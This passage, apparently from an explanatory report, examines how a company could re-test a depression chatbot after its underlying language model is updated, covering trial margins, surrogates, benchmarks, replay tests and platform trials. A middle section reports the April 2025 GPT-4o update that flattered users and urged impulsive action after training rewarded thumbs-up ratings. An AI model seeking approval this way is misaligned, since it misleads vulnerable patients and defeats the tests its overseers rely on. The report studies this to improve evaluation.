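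Even allowing a loss of 0.8 points may be too generous, because that trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list. If the chatbot would have beaten a sham app by only 1 point, a loss of 0.8 would remove most of the benefit of its therapeutic content.

The company also has to say what patients get in return for the loss. A patient might reasonably accept slightly less benefit from a chatbot that is safer or costs half as much. If the only advantage is a lower computing bill for the company, there is little reason to ask patients to accept any loss. A forced update is harder to judge, because the old model is about to disappear and the only alternative is no chatbot. Patients may then be better off with a version that fails the noninferiority test, provided it still helps. But the company should say that the new version failed the test and stop advertising the old version's result.

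Clinicians and patients should therefore help choose the margin, and someone outside the company should approve it before testing begins. An FDA change plan provides that outside approval, since the agency sees the passing scores in advance. But clinicians and patients help choose the margin only if the company consults them.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a new version raises the success rate from 80% to 81% for nine patients in ten, and lowers it from 80% to 70% for the rest, who might be people writing in their second language. The overall rate falls by only 0.1 points, so the new version would pass the trial nearly 90% of the time, even though the smaller group's success rate fell by 10 points, twice the margin.

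To prevent this, the company can name the groups in advance and require the new version to pass a test in each. Zhang and colleagues show that the company doesn't need a stricter error rate for each test, because a version that is unacceptable for any group can be released only if it passes that group's test. But this requirement makes good versions much harder to approve. If a version has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten separate groups, its chance of passing in all ten is about 35%.

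Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with software that reads handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test images for each digit and a tolerance of 3 points. The procedure kept the old model in all five runs, even when further training on all ten digits had produced models with higher average accuracy.

A trial has to be even larger to test the new version in a small group of patients. For a group that makes up 10% of patients, the company would have to enroll about 13,450 people per version to keep the same margin and power. For a group that makes up 2%, as patients in immediate danger might, it would need about 67,000. If it can't recruit that many, it has to keep the old version for as long as the developer allows, or release the new one without trial evidence that it is safe for the patients it could harm most.

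## Whether benchmarks and other quick tests can stand in for patient outcomes

Most companies can't enroll thousands of patients for every update, so they look for something quicker to measure. A developer can test a new model in a few hours on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. If benchmark scores reliably predicted how patients would fare, the app company could skip most of its trials.

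### What a surrogate outcome has to do

A surrogate outcome is a quick measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome people care about. Some surrogates have failed badly. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial comparing two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, versus 26 of 743 on the placebo. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs given accelerated FDA approval based on a surrogate never reach full approval after trials with clinical outcomes.

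In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice worked out what makes a surrogate valid. Researchers usually state his criteria as four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they received.

If A is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the last condition is P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S). The heart drugs violated it because, among patients with the same number of irregular beats, those taking the drugs were more likely to die. Checking this condition requires a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome, so validating a surrogate requires first running some of the trials it is supposed to replace.

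### Predicting which patients improve and which versions work

Prentice's conditions apply to something that researchers measure in each patient. A benchmark score describes a version of the model, so all 150 people in the depression trial's chatbot group would have the same score.

The company could instead have clinicians rate each patient's conversations. But ratings could mislead the company in the same way as counts of patients who make weekly plans, because motivated patients may have better conversations and also recover sooner whatever the chatbot writes. Ratings would then predict which patients improve, even if a higher-rated version helped patients no more than a lower-rated one. Ratings justify skipping a trial only if a change in ratings between versions predicts a change in the treatment effect.

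Using an AI model's predictions as the surrogate has the same problem. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* examines a method in which a model learns from untreated patients how measurements such as heart recordings relate to later disease, then scores treated patients before and after treatment. A drug could improve the recording, and with it the score, without slowing the disease.

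To find out whether a score predicts treatment effects, researchers need several versions that have both a score and a trial result. They could then fit a line:

τₖ = a + b × sₖ + uₖ

Here sₖ is the score of version k, τₖ is its treatment effect, and uₖ is the part of the effect that the score doesn't predict. Two versions always fit a line perfectly, so they can't test it. To be statistically significant, the correlation has to exceed 0.997 with three versions and 0.63 with ten.

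Even ten versions might not allow a useful prediction. Suppose ten huge trials measured the effects almost exactly, and the effects scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the line predicts a 3-point effect for a new version with a typical score, the 95% range for its true effect runs from about 1.8 to 4.2. The true effect could therefore be 1.2 points smaller than predicted, but the margin calculated from the company's first trial allows a loss of only 0.8. New models also tend to score higher than all their predecessors, so predicting their effects means extending the line beyond the data.

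### Experiments that compared many models

Two experiments come close to this design, although neither involved patients. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Training compute is only a proxy for benchmark scores, but scores generally rise with it, and in this experiment so did the speed and quality of the translators' work.

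A later experiment under the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), also used 13 models and a control group, this time for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The quality of the models' own output rose steadily with compute, but the quality of the work people did with them stayed flat across model generations. Predicting people's results from the models' solo scores would therefore have been a mistake. Whether higher scores lead to better work by users seems to depend on the task, and there is no particular reason to expect therapy to resemble translation.

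Trials with patients provide less evidence, because most tested a single model and so can't show how much a better one would have helped. In a single-model trial in Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues measured both clinicians' records and patients' health, and only the records clearly improved.

### The Oxford study of people using chatbots

The best-known test of whether models' scores carry over to use by the public is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026 by Bean, Payne and colleagues. The team, led by the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read a medical scenario as if it were happening to them, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. They then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the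 right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Participants were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one while talking with a participant | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
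|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| No chatbot provided | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

The control group, who had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used one. Working alone, the models chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants using the models chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

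Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Two people described a brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That person received advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Participants also received an average of 2.21 suggested conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and were poor at picking the right ones.

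Bean and colleagues checked whether quicker tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The team also replaced the participants with users simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time, but their answers were far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose correctly or none did. Where simulated users' accuracy at choosing an action was 10 percentage points higher, real users' accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated users' accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated to real users' accuracy.

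These comparisons are mostly between scenarios, though, and the app company needs to compare versions of its model. They show that MedQA is a poor guide to which medical problems a chatbot's users will struggle with. Some of the question sets were also tiny, with only six questions on tinnitus, and that alone would weaken a correlation. The study has only three data points on whether a higher-scoring model helps people more, and they are not encouraging. Command R+ did worst when tested without users, but it named a relevant condition most often in conversation (though that lead may be due to chance), and its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

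### What newer studies found

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether such gains would help real users or only widen the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with people.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) found that part of the gap may be fixable. They offered a chatbot built on Google's Gemini to 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, and randomly assigned each user to one of five prompts. One prompt let the user lead the conversation. The other four made the model gather more information and were on average about 28% more accurate, meaning that the model's five most likely diagnoses more often included the one a clinician had given the user.

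An exam question supplies all the facts at once, so a benchmark like MedQA would probably have missed most of the difference between these prompts. But every participant in Breda and colleagues' study talked to an AI, and only 1,228 reported a clinician's diagnosis to check against. The study also scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people concluded from it. Better interviewing wouldn't fix people's failure to use a relevant suggestion. In the Oxford study, the models named a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but participants named one in only about a third of their answers.

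A larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, could add evidence on newer models. According to its registry entry, 6,360 people used either an AI chatbot running on DeepSeek models or an ordinary internet search, and the trial ended in July 2025. The researchers also planned to compare people using the chatbot with the model working alone.

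### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests with real users can also mislead a company if they measure the wrong thing. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

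Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts and covered math, coding, chat and personality. The company then gave the new version to a small share of users in A/B tests, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

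An A/B test is a kind of randomized trial, so the trouble here was the choice of outcome, not loyal users selecting themselves. People can enjoy a reply that is bad for them, and they often can't tell a good medical answer from a poor one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated some chatbots' medical answers clearly higher than others', while ten laypeople rated all the chatbots about equally well. The sample is very small, but the result fits what happened with GPT-4o.

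OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for the update, and then counted the same kind of rating in the A/B test. Approval may be a decent sign of helpfulness as long as people mostly approve of replies that helped them. Once training rewards approval directly, a model can get it without helping, and Prentice's fourth condition fails. A depression chatbot trained this way might learn to agree with a patient who writes that life is hopeless. The patient might well give that reply a thumbs-up, although questioning such thoughts is a large part of the therapy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

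Several changes in the update had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but the company suspected that together they caused the problem. An app company that tests a new model and a new system prompt one at a time could likewise miss a problem that the two cause together.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a trial running on ChatGPT that week would have included several days of the sycophantic version. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. This addresses sycophancy, but the next harmful update may again change something nobody thought to measure.

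### How medicine carries evidence across product changes

Regulators do accept shortcuts for some medical products. Each relies on particular knowledge about how the product works.

The maker of a generic tablet usually doesn't repeat the original drug's trials. Instead, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products at different times, and researchers measure the drug in their blood. To accept the two as bioequivalent, the FDA generally requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original to lie entirely between 80% and 125%, for both total exposure and peak level. Equal blood levels should produce equal effects because both tablets contain the same molecule, which has to travel through the blood to reach its target. Many skin creams and inhalers act directly on the skin or lungs, so regulators usually want other tests for them.

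A chatbot has no equivalent of the blood level. Its whole effect comes through the words on the screen, but two versions never produce the same words, and nobody knows which differences matter to someone with depression.

Biologics, drugs made in living cells, offer a closer parallel. A new filter or factory can slightly alter the product, much as retraining alters a model. Under ICH Q5E, an international guideline from 2004, the manufacturer compares the product from before and after the change. The two must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough to be confident that the remaining differences won't make the drug less safe or effective. If laboratory tests leave doubts, it has to run studies in animals or people. Skipping those studies depends on years of measuring features such as sugar chains and clumping in batches whose effects on patients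 are known.

Even that knowledge is incomplete. In 1998, before the guideline existed, the maker of the anemia drug Eprex replaced a stabilizing ingredient. Over the next few years, well over 100 patients developed antibodies that shut down their production of red blood cells. The harm was far too rare for an ordinary trial to detect.

The app company could draw up its own list of features, such as how often the chatbot asks a question, how long its replies are and how often it challenges a gloomy thought. Comparing two versions on these features would be easy, but the company lacks evidence linking each feature to recovery. It could start to build that evidence by recording the same features in every trial. Even so, it would know less than a drug manufacturer, which knows what it changed in its own factory.

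Influenza vaccines change almost every year to keep up with the virus, and manufacturers don't run a new trial of whether each one prevents illness. For years, European regulators asked for a small study of each season's vaccine, with at least 50 younger and 50 older adults, to see how many developed enough antibodies. Decades of research had linked antibodies to protection. In adults, a level of 40 on the standard test goes with roughly half the usual risk of infection. Still, US government estimates of the vaccine's effectiveness range from 60% in 2010–11 to 19% in 2014–15, when the main circulating virus had drifted from the vaccine strain. European regulators have since dropped the small studies and put more weight on monitoring how well each vaccine protects people.

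Antibodies are a better surrogate than a benchmark score partly because researchers measure them in people who have had the vaccine. The nearest equivalent for the depression chatbot might be the change in PHQ-9 scores after two weeks, in a trial that randomly assigns patients to the old or new version. If two-week differences between versions predicted eight-week differences, the company could save six weeks per update. Each trial might still need about as many patients, because a small difference at two weeks is about as hard to detect as a small difference at eight.

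### Replaying the same cases

Quick tests are more useful for rejecting a bad update than for approving a good one. If a new version tells a suicidal patient to cheer up, the company can reject it without a trial. The most practical way to find such failures is replay, which means sending the same stored messages to the old and new versions and comparing the replies.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the version and settings such as temperature, and starting a fresh session for each case so that earlier ones can't influence it. It also recommends pairing the results by case. Suppose the company replays 400 messages, and the old version handles 360 of them well (90%) and the new one 346 (86.5%). If the results are treated as separate samples, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.12). But if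 the versions differed on only 30 messages, and the old one did better on 22 of those, McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements, gives p = 0.01, so the new version is probably worse.

Some of those 30 disagreements may be random variation. If the company runs every message ten times on each version, it can distinguish messages that the new version nearly always gets wrong from those that both versions sometimes get wrong. Programmers can try to fix the first kind.

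Replaying stored patient messages works well for testing single replies but badly for testing whole conversations. If the old chatbot asked how a patient had slept, the patient's next stored message is about sleep, even if the new version asked about work instead. The company can avoid this mismatch by giving the new version the stored conversation so far and grading only its next reply, but then it can't see how the patient's conversation with the new version would have continued.

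Simulated patients can respond to whatever the chatbot writes. McKinney and colleagues warn that such simulations usually need validation of their own, and the Oxford results show why. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests testing an assistant with several different simulators as a practical proxy for how well it will work with people. This is sensible, but the simulators may share a fault, such as describing symptoms more completely than a frightened person would.

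Stored cases also become less useful once they are public, because developers may train new models on them. This tends to favor the newer version, whose training data is more likely to include the answers, so a bad update is more likely to pass. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios to avoid this problem. The app company should keep its cases private, add new ones regularly, and check whether its contract lets the model developer train on what it sends.

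The replies also need grading, and companies often use another language model for this because clinicians can't read thousands of replies for every update. McKinney and colleagues advise keeping the grader fixed throughout a study and choosing it from a different model family, because models can grade output from their own family much more favorably. Sunkavalli's essay graders shifted a lot between versions, which is another reason to keep the grader fixed.

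Using several benchmarks doesn't help much if they all rely on the same grader. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models. Whether two benchmarks used a model as grader was a better predictor of how similar their results were than whether they were supposed to measure the same concept. The finding held when the researchers replaced one grading model with another. If three model-graded tests all favor the new chatbot, the reason may only be that grading models give its style higher scores. Clinicians should therefore grade a sample of the replies too, without knowing which version wrote them. A fair standard is for the grading model to agree with the clinicians as often as they agree with one another.

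## Trial designs that let the product change

Quick tests can't replace trials, but the trials described so far work best if the app company doesn't change its product during the trial. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) argued that freezing health software often wastes the trial. While researchers recruit, phones change and users come to expect more of an app. A large trial also uncovers faults that small pilots missed. If the chatbot sends some patients their reminders at 3 a.m., a team that has frozen the software must keep testing it for months without fixing the fault.

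The team could also fix the fault without reporting it, which makes the published result unreliable, or fix it and report the change, which leaves readers unsure what the trial tested. Murray and colleagues (2016) argued instead that researchers should run a randomized trial only once the product and its delivery are stable. That is good advice for the maker of a scripted app, who decides when to stop editing, but a company whose app runs on another developer's language model would have to wait for that developer to stop releasing models.

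### Testing a principle instead of a version

Mohr and colleagues propose testing the principle behind a product, meaning the strategies it uses to change behavior and the outcome they should improve. Researchers write this down before the trial as a principle statement. For the depression chatbot, it might describe an app that uses daily conversation to help adults plan activities and question gloomy thoughts, in order to reduce depression. The team must keep the statement and the primary outcome fixed, but may change other features as long as the change doesn't indirectly alter the principle.

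Their example is MyFitnessPal, a weight-loss app that relied on setting goals, logging food and exercise, and getting feedback. Adding a barcode scanner would fit that principle because it only makes logging easier, but adding a social network would not, because users might then lose weight to avoid embarrassment in front of friends.

By the same reasoning, the app company could fix the 3 a.m. reminders or instruct the chatbot to ask for a day and time for each plan, but it could not add a weekly call from a nurse. Replacing the model is harder to classify. It nominally leaves both strategies in place, but a new model can introduce a strategy that nobody chose, as happened when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

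Mohr and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much use to expect of each feature, so the team has a reason to step in when use falls short. The team should compare each proposed change with the first version as well as the latest, because several harmless edits can add up to a different product. The people choosing the changes can see how patients use the chatbot, but they should not see the control group's data, so that they don't know how the trial is going.

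If patients then improve more than the control group, the trial shows that an app built on this principle can reduce depression. Developers could cite that finding for a later version built on the same principle, but the size of the effect would still be an average over the versions used in the trial.

### Principles that fit any result

No trial can refute a principle that is stated too loosely. Suppose the company had written only that "supportive conversation with an AI improves mood". Almost every chatbot fits that description, including ordinary ChatGPT. If patients improved, the company would credit the principle, and if they didn't, it could blame the version tested and try again. Mohr and colleagues recognize part of this problem, pointing out that a statement covering every detail effectively freezes the product, while one that leaves out the technology could describe a treatment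 without an app.

The statistical model they sketch for a series of versions has a similar weakness. Leaving aside how much each patient uses the app, it treats the effect of version t as

τₜ = β × vₜ

Here β is the effect of an ideal version, and vₜ is the fraction of that effect, between 0 and 1, that version t achieves. Suppose three versions have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points. The ideal effect could be 4 points, with the versions at 25%, 50% and 75% of it, or 10 points, with the versions at 10%, 20% and 30%. Both fit the data perfectly, so researchers can't tell from the trial how good an ideal version would be. Mohr and colleagues offer the model as an illustration that needs refining. Until then, researchers should report the effect of each version but not the ideal effect.

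The company can answer the objection by stating in advance which results would count against its principle. It might require the chatbot to get at least half of its patients to make a plan each week. If a version meets that requirement and patients still do no better than the control group, the principle has failed. If a version misses the requirement, it hasn't put the principle into practice, so the trial hasn't tested the principle.

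A waiting list is also the wrong comparator for testing a principle. Mohr and colleagues write that the strongest test is to withhold the principle from some participants, so the control group would need a sham chatbot that never plans activities or questions thoughts. Even a well-designed trial of a principle is weak evidence of safety, because dangerous replies come from a particular version of the chatbot.

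### Dropping the weaker versions

Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had proposed a method called CEEBIT in *Continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies* (2013). A clinic network or app marketplace offers several products, or several versions of one product, and collects outcomes from the people who use them. It drops those with poorer outcomes and can add new ones at any time, so evaluation before release and monitoring afterward become a single process.

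How people get their version matters most. The comparison is fair if chance decides, but not if users choose for themselves.

The rule for dropping a version matters too. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 patients to each of two versions, scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, and one version is truly better by 1 point. The better version will come out ahead about 88% of the time, but the difference will be statistically significant only about 22% of the time. A trial that drops a version only after a significant difference would usually keep both. Mohr and colleagues suggest accepting a p-value below 0.5 when choosing between two possible fixes during a trial, which in a one-sided test means picking whichever looks better. That is sensible when either fix would be acceptable, but far too lenient for deciding whether an update is safe.

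Like a noninferiority trial of two useless apps, CEEBIT can keep a product that helps nobody, because it has no untreated group. The winner's results will also look too good. Among ten equally good versions with 100 patients each, the winner will on average look 0.9 points better than it is, so the company should measure it again in new patients. Anis, Benzies and colleagues (2025) reviewed faster alternatives to traditional trials for children's health in *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* and judged most of them underdeveloped, which weakens researchers' ability to attribute outcomes to the treatment.

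### A platform trial with versions as arms

In a platform trial, treatments join and leave while the trial continues, and they usually share a control group. The app company could make each new version an arm of the trial. Testing three versions at once, with 150 patients per group, would take 600 people instead of the 900 needed for three separate trials. Such trials can also share their protocol and oversight, as the FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) points out.

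The design identifies each version's effect among patients who enrolled while that version was open. If two versions were open together, researchers can compare them directly. But the company has to keep recruiting and following patients for as long as it updates the product, and each arm fills more slowly when more arms are open. If the model developer retires a model early, that model's arm closes while patients are still in treatment.

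A trial can also fail in a subtler way, by reusing old control patients. When a new arm opens, the trial already has data from people assigned to the waiting list months before. As *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2024) explains, including these patients makes the control group larger without recruiting more people, but they joined at a different time, when patients may have been improving at a different rate.

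Suppose a platform trial of the depression chatbot finds these average improvements on the PHQ-9:

| Group | Enrolled in spring | Enrolled in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 2 points | 3 points |
| March version | 5 points | 6 points |
| September version | Not yet in the trial | 5 points |

Everyone did a point better in autumn, perhaps because the company had begun recruiting through clinics. The September version has an effect of 2 points compared with the autumn waiting list, but 3 points compared with the spring waiting list, which makes it look as good as the March version. If the company used the spring comparison, it would miss a loss of 1 point, which is more than the 0.8-point margin calculated from its first trial.

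Pooling the two waiting lists gives an estimate of 2.5 points. With 150 patients in each group and the same variation as before, pooling lowers the standard error only from 0.69 to 0.60. If the September version did nothing, the pooled comparison would wrongly show a benefit about 13% of the time instead of 2.5%.

Researchers can try to remove the time trend with a regression model:

expected outcome = η₀ + θₖ + τₛ

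Here η₀ is the control group's average in the first period, θₖ is the effect of version k, and τₛ is the shift in period s. A new period starts whenever an arm opens or closes. Because the March version ran in both seasons, researchers can compare the September version with the March version in autumn, and the March version with the waiting list in spring. If no other arm had continued from spring to autumn, the spring waiting list would add nothing to the estimate.

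The model assumes that time shifts every group by the same amount, which may not hold for chatbots. If more people start using ChatGPT, those on a waiting list may gain more from it than those who already have a chatbot. The March version could also drift, as the pinned release of GPT-4.1 did in Facchini's audit. According to *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021), the gain in efficiency can outweigh the risk of bias, especially in small trials, but unequal time trends can bias the result. PharmTech (2026) reports that the FDA's revised draft guidance for drugs, from June 2026, recommends that the main comparison use control patients who were eligible for the new treatment at the same time. The app company should do the same and keep the spring patients for a secondary analysis.

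### Rolling out an update in random order

Companies often release an update to some users before others. If they randomize the order, users still waiting become a control group on the old version. This design identifies the effect of switching existing users to the new version while others stay on the old one. It costs little because the company already has the users, although it still has to persuade them to fill in the PHQ-9.

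The old version has to remain available until the last group switches. If the company divides its users into four groups and switches one group every eight weeks, starting immediately, the last group stays on the old version for 24 weeks. Three months' notice of the old version's withdrawal, as with GPT-4.1, leaves time for only two groups. If the groups switched faster, some patients would change versions before their eight weeks were up.

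Time trends can distort the results here too, because most data on the old version come from early in the rollout and most data on the new one from late. Researchers must therefore compare groups within the same weeks. The design also fails if the company starts with volunteers or paying customers instead of a random group. Once everyone has switched, no comparison group remains for measuring the update's long-term effect. Existing users also bring habits from the old version, so researchers can't learn from them how well the new one would work for someone starting treatment.

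### A lasting control group

To measure the combined effect of many updates, the company could keep a small random group on the original version for years. Comparing that group with patients on the updated version would reveal bio-creep. However, only an open-weight model would reliably remain available for that long. If an update fixes a dangerous fault in how the chatbot handles suicidal patients, the control group must get the fix too, so it would no longer be on the original version.

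A long-term control group without any chatbot would show whether the product still helps at all. Such a group is hard to justify once a trial has found a benefit, because its members would go without a treatment that probably works. Members are also hard to retain, and people who agree to go without AI may be as unusual as the programmers who were willing to do so in METR's experiment.

Others would stay in the control group but use a different chatbot. Suppose the depression chatbot lowers scores by 3 points and a rival works equally well. If 10% of the control group uses the rival, the measured effect is 2.7 points. If that share grows to 50%, the measured effect falls to 1.5 points, even if the product hasn't changed.

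Mohr and colleagues describe a "cumulative trial" that avoids some of these problems. Researchers run a series of small trials, each testing a new version against the same control condition. New people join each trial, so nobody has to wait years. The company could give the control groups a digital workbook like the one in the Limbic Care trial. A workbook offers patients some help, and no model developer can retire or alter it. Each trial would still need enough people to detect what may be a small advantage over the workbook.

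### Randomizing single prompts and messages

Researchers can also randomize the same patient many times. In a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART), they reassign patients at set points, depending on how each has responded so far, with the aim of finding the best sequence of steps. For instance, researchers might randomly assign patients who haven't opened the chatbot for two weeks to get daily reminders or none.

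The company could go further and randomly assign each patient one of two system prompts every day. With 150 patients over 56 days, that makes 8,400 assignments. If patients make a plan on 40% of days with the old prompt, and each day is independent of the others, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 43%. This design identifies the immediate effect of a prompt with far fewer patients than most trials need.

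Days are not fully independent, though. A patient who plans the whole week on Monday doesn't need a plan on Tuesday, whichever prompt is used that day. Every patient also gets a mixture of both prompts, so the company can't tell from PHQ-9 scores after eight weeks which prompt works better against depression. It would have to assume that more plans mean less depression. The design suits reminders and small edits to the prompt, but it is poor for comparing whole models, because a chatbot that changed its manner from day to day might drive patients away.

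### Advice from people who run uplift trials

Similar problems arise in human uplift trials, which measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. The 16 studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and six concerned biology or biological risks.

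Paskov and colleagues rated nine problems by how much each stems from the nature of language models. Only changes to the model during a study got the highest rating. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity study, had seen a model start refusing more requests even though its name stayed the same. The team could no longer get the earlier version.

Paskov and colleagues think the comparison between groups may remain valid if a change reaches all participants at once, although the result then applies to a changing product. They worry more about participants having different versions at the same time. Like the update halfway through the depression trial, this is a bigger problem for comparing versions than for comparing the chatbot with a waiting list.

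The main advice is to get providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label both the model and its configuration. Providers could also let researchers use old versions in a secure setting. One interviewee wanted companies, which often release products in stages anyway, to plan those releases with academics. All of this depends on the providers, and a small app company has little power to demand such terms. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

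Another interviewee complained that readers confuse how well people perform using a model today with how well they might perform after several years of practice. Even an unchanged model could have a different effect next year because its users have become more skilled. Repeating the study would require new participants. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs.

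### What a trial has to record

None of these designs works if researchers don't know who used which version. CONSORT-AI already calls for reporting the version and any changes during the trial. Its companion for trial protocols, SPIRIT-AI, calls for planning how to handle updates before the trial begins, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The consensus recommendations in *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions* (2024) also call for reporting why and how often updates occurred, and whether each was technical or changed the content. Researchers should also agree with the ethics committee on which changes they will report to it.

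For the depression chatbot, the record might look like this:

| Date and version | Change | Who made it, and why | Kind | Patients enrolled: chatbot / waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, version 1.0 | Trial starts with a dated model release, prompt file 1 and temperature 0.7 | – | – | 62 / 60 |
| April 13, version 1.1 | Reminders move from 3 a.m. to the morning | App company, to fix a time-zone fault | Technical | 45 / 47 |
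| May 18, version 1.2 | Prompt file 2 asks for a day and time for each plan | App company, because plans were vague | Content | 30 / 31 |
| June 9, version 1.3 | Replies to the weekly test messages become shorter | Probably the model developer, unannounced | Unknown, treated as content | 13 / 12 |

The report should then give outcomes for each row, with waiting-list patients grouped by the same enrollment dates. It should also give the number of patients who changed versions during their eight weeks. Thirteen patients are far too few to judge version 1.3, but publishing their results lets other researchers combine them with later data. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends checking whether the main result depends on changes to the AI system during the study. Here, the researchers could repeat the analysis using only patients who finished before May 18.

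The trial team should save the full text of every prompt file and record, with each reply, the date and the model name that the provider returned. It should also keep the replies to the weekly test messages, because they may be the only way to compare the model's behavior with a successor's after the developer retires it.

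## Competing standards for re-validating a frontier model after an update

Re-validation is the testing an updated version needs before its maker may rely on evidence gathered for an earlier one. The app company can learn what to re-validate from a complete record of changes, but not how much testing is enough. There are five main standards for how much is enough, and most real proposals combine several.

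| Standard | Trigger | Evidence required | Who pays | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new trial | Every major version | A randomized trial with patients | The app company | Withholding better versions; ignoring "minor" updates that matter |
| Comparability testing | Any change that might affect treatment | Side-by-side tests, and a trial only if the versions differ | The app company | Passing a version that differs in some way nobody measured |
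| A license | A first examination, then re-examination on a schedule or after a change | Examination results and a period of supervised use | The app company, perhaps sharing the cost of a common examination | Passing a version that knows the answers but doesn't help patients |
| Release first, then monitor | Signs of trouble after release | Records of real use | The app company and clinics | Finding harm only after patients have suffered it |
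| Pinning | None, as long as the version stays the same | The original trial | The model developer, which may charge for it | Keeping patients on an outdated version, then losing it anyway |

Requiring a new trial delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose 100,000 people a year start using the depression chatbot, and testing a new version takes a year. If the new version would raise the success rate from 80% to 85%, 5,000 fewer patients improve because of the delay. If it would lower the rate to 75%, 5,000 more do. A company that expects good and bad updates equally often therefore gains nothing on average from the delay itself. It gains after the trial, when it can reject the bad versions, but by then the developer may have retired both models in the trial.

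A rule for "major versions" also depends on how developers number their models. In Sunkavalli's essay-grading study, the average score changed about three times as much from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 as from 4 to 4.5.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is the fullest official treatment of these choices. The agency published it on August 18, 2026, as a discussion paper rather than guidance, with 26 questions for the public. According to the FDA, the paper proposes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. It also doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

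Formal policy could be years away. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, accepting change plans as early as 2020.

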